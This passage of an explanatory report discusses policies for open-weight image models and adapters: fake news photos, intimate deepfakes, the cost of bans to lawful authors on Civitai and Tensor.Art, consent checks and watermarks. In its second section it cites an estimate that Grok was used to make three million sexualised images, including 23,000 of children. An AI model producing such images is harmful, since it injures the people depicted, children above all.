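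None of these three measures deals with a fake photograph of a flood or a missile strike. Laws on fraud, defamation or elections may apply to some fake news pictures, depending on what the person posting them claimed and who was harmed. A general ban on realistic fakes would also cover satire, film-making and illustration. This may be one reason legislators have started with intimate images, where harm and lack of consent are easier to define.

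### The cost to lawful users

These controls can reduce the benefits of open release. Researchers who build detectors need the weights. Black Forest Labs argues that open release supports competition and research and lets outside developers build tools the company would not have thought of. Its founders' open models have been downloaded more than 400 million times.

Closed services can also fail to prevent misuse. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok to make three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, however, the operator of a closed service can correct such a failure for every user at once.

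How much lawful authors lose depends on how precisely a host or law defines what it prohibits. Civitai bans any depiction of a real person, "regardless of context or rating", so people who made adapters for respectful portraits of public figures lost them, as did people who made adapters for sexual deepfakes. Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models as well as celebrity ones, which affected authors whose work depicted no real person. Civitai also blocked visitors from the United Kingdom in July 2025, according to a list of sites affected by the Online Safety Act that Wagner and Cetinic cite, so people there who made landscape or cartoon adapters lost access too.

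Requiring evidence of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues propose, would be less restrictive than a complete ban. Authors could upload models of themselves or of paid performers, but the host would have to check documents and protect private information. An audit could confirm that the 85% of adapters not flagged as depicting a real person were described correctly, without asking their authors for anything. A mistaken match would still waste an honest author's time, so hosts should have a person review the images before removing a model.

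For realism adapters, a host could require only an accurate description and, where the base model supports one, a content watermark, and ban only accounts that advertise the adapter for deception. These rules would not stop a forger who doesn't disclose their plans.
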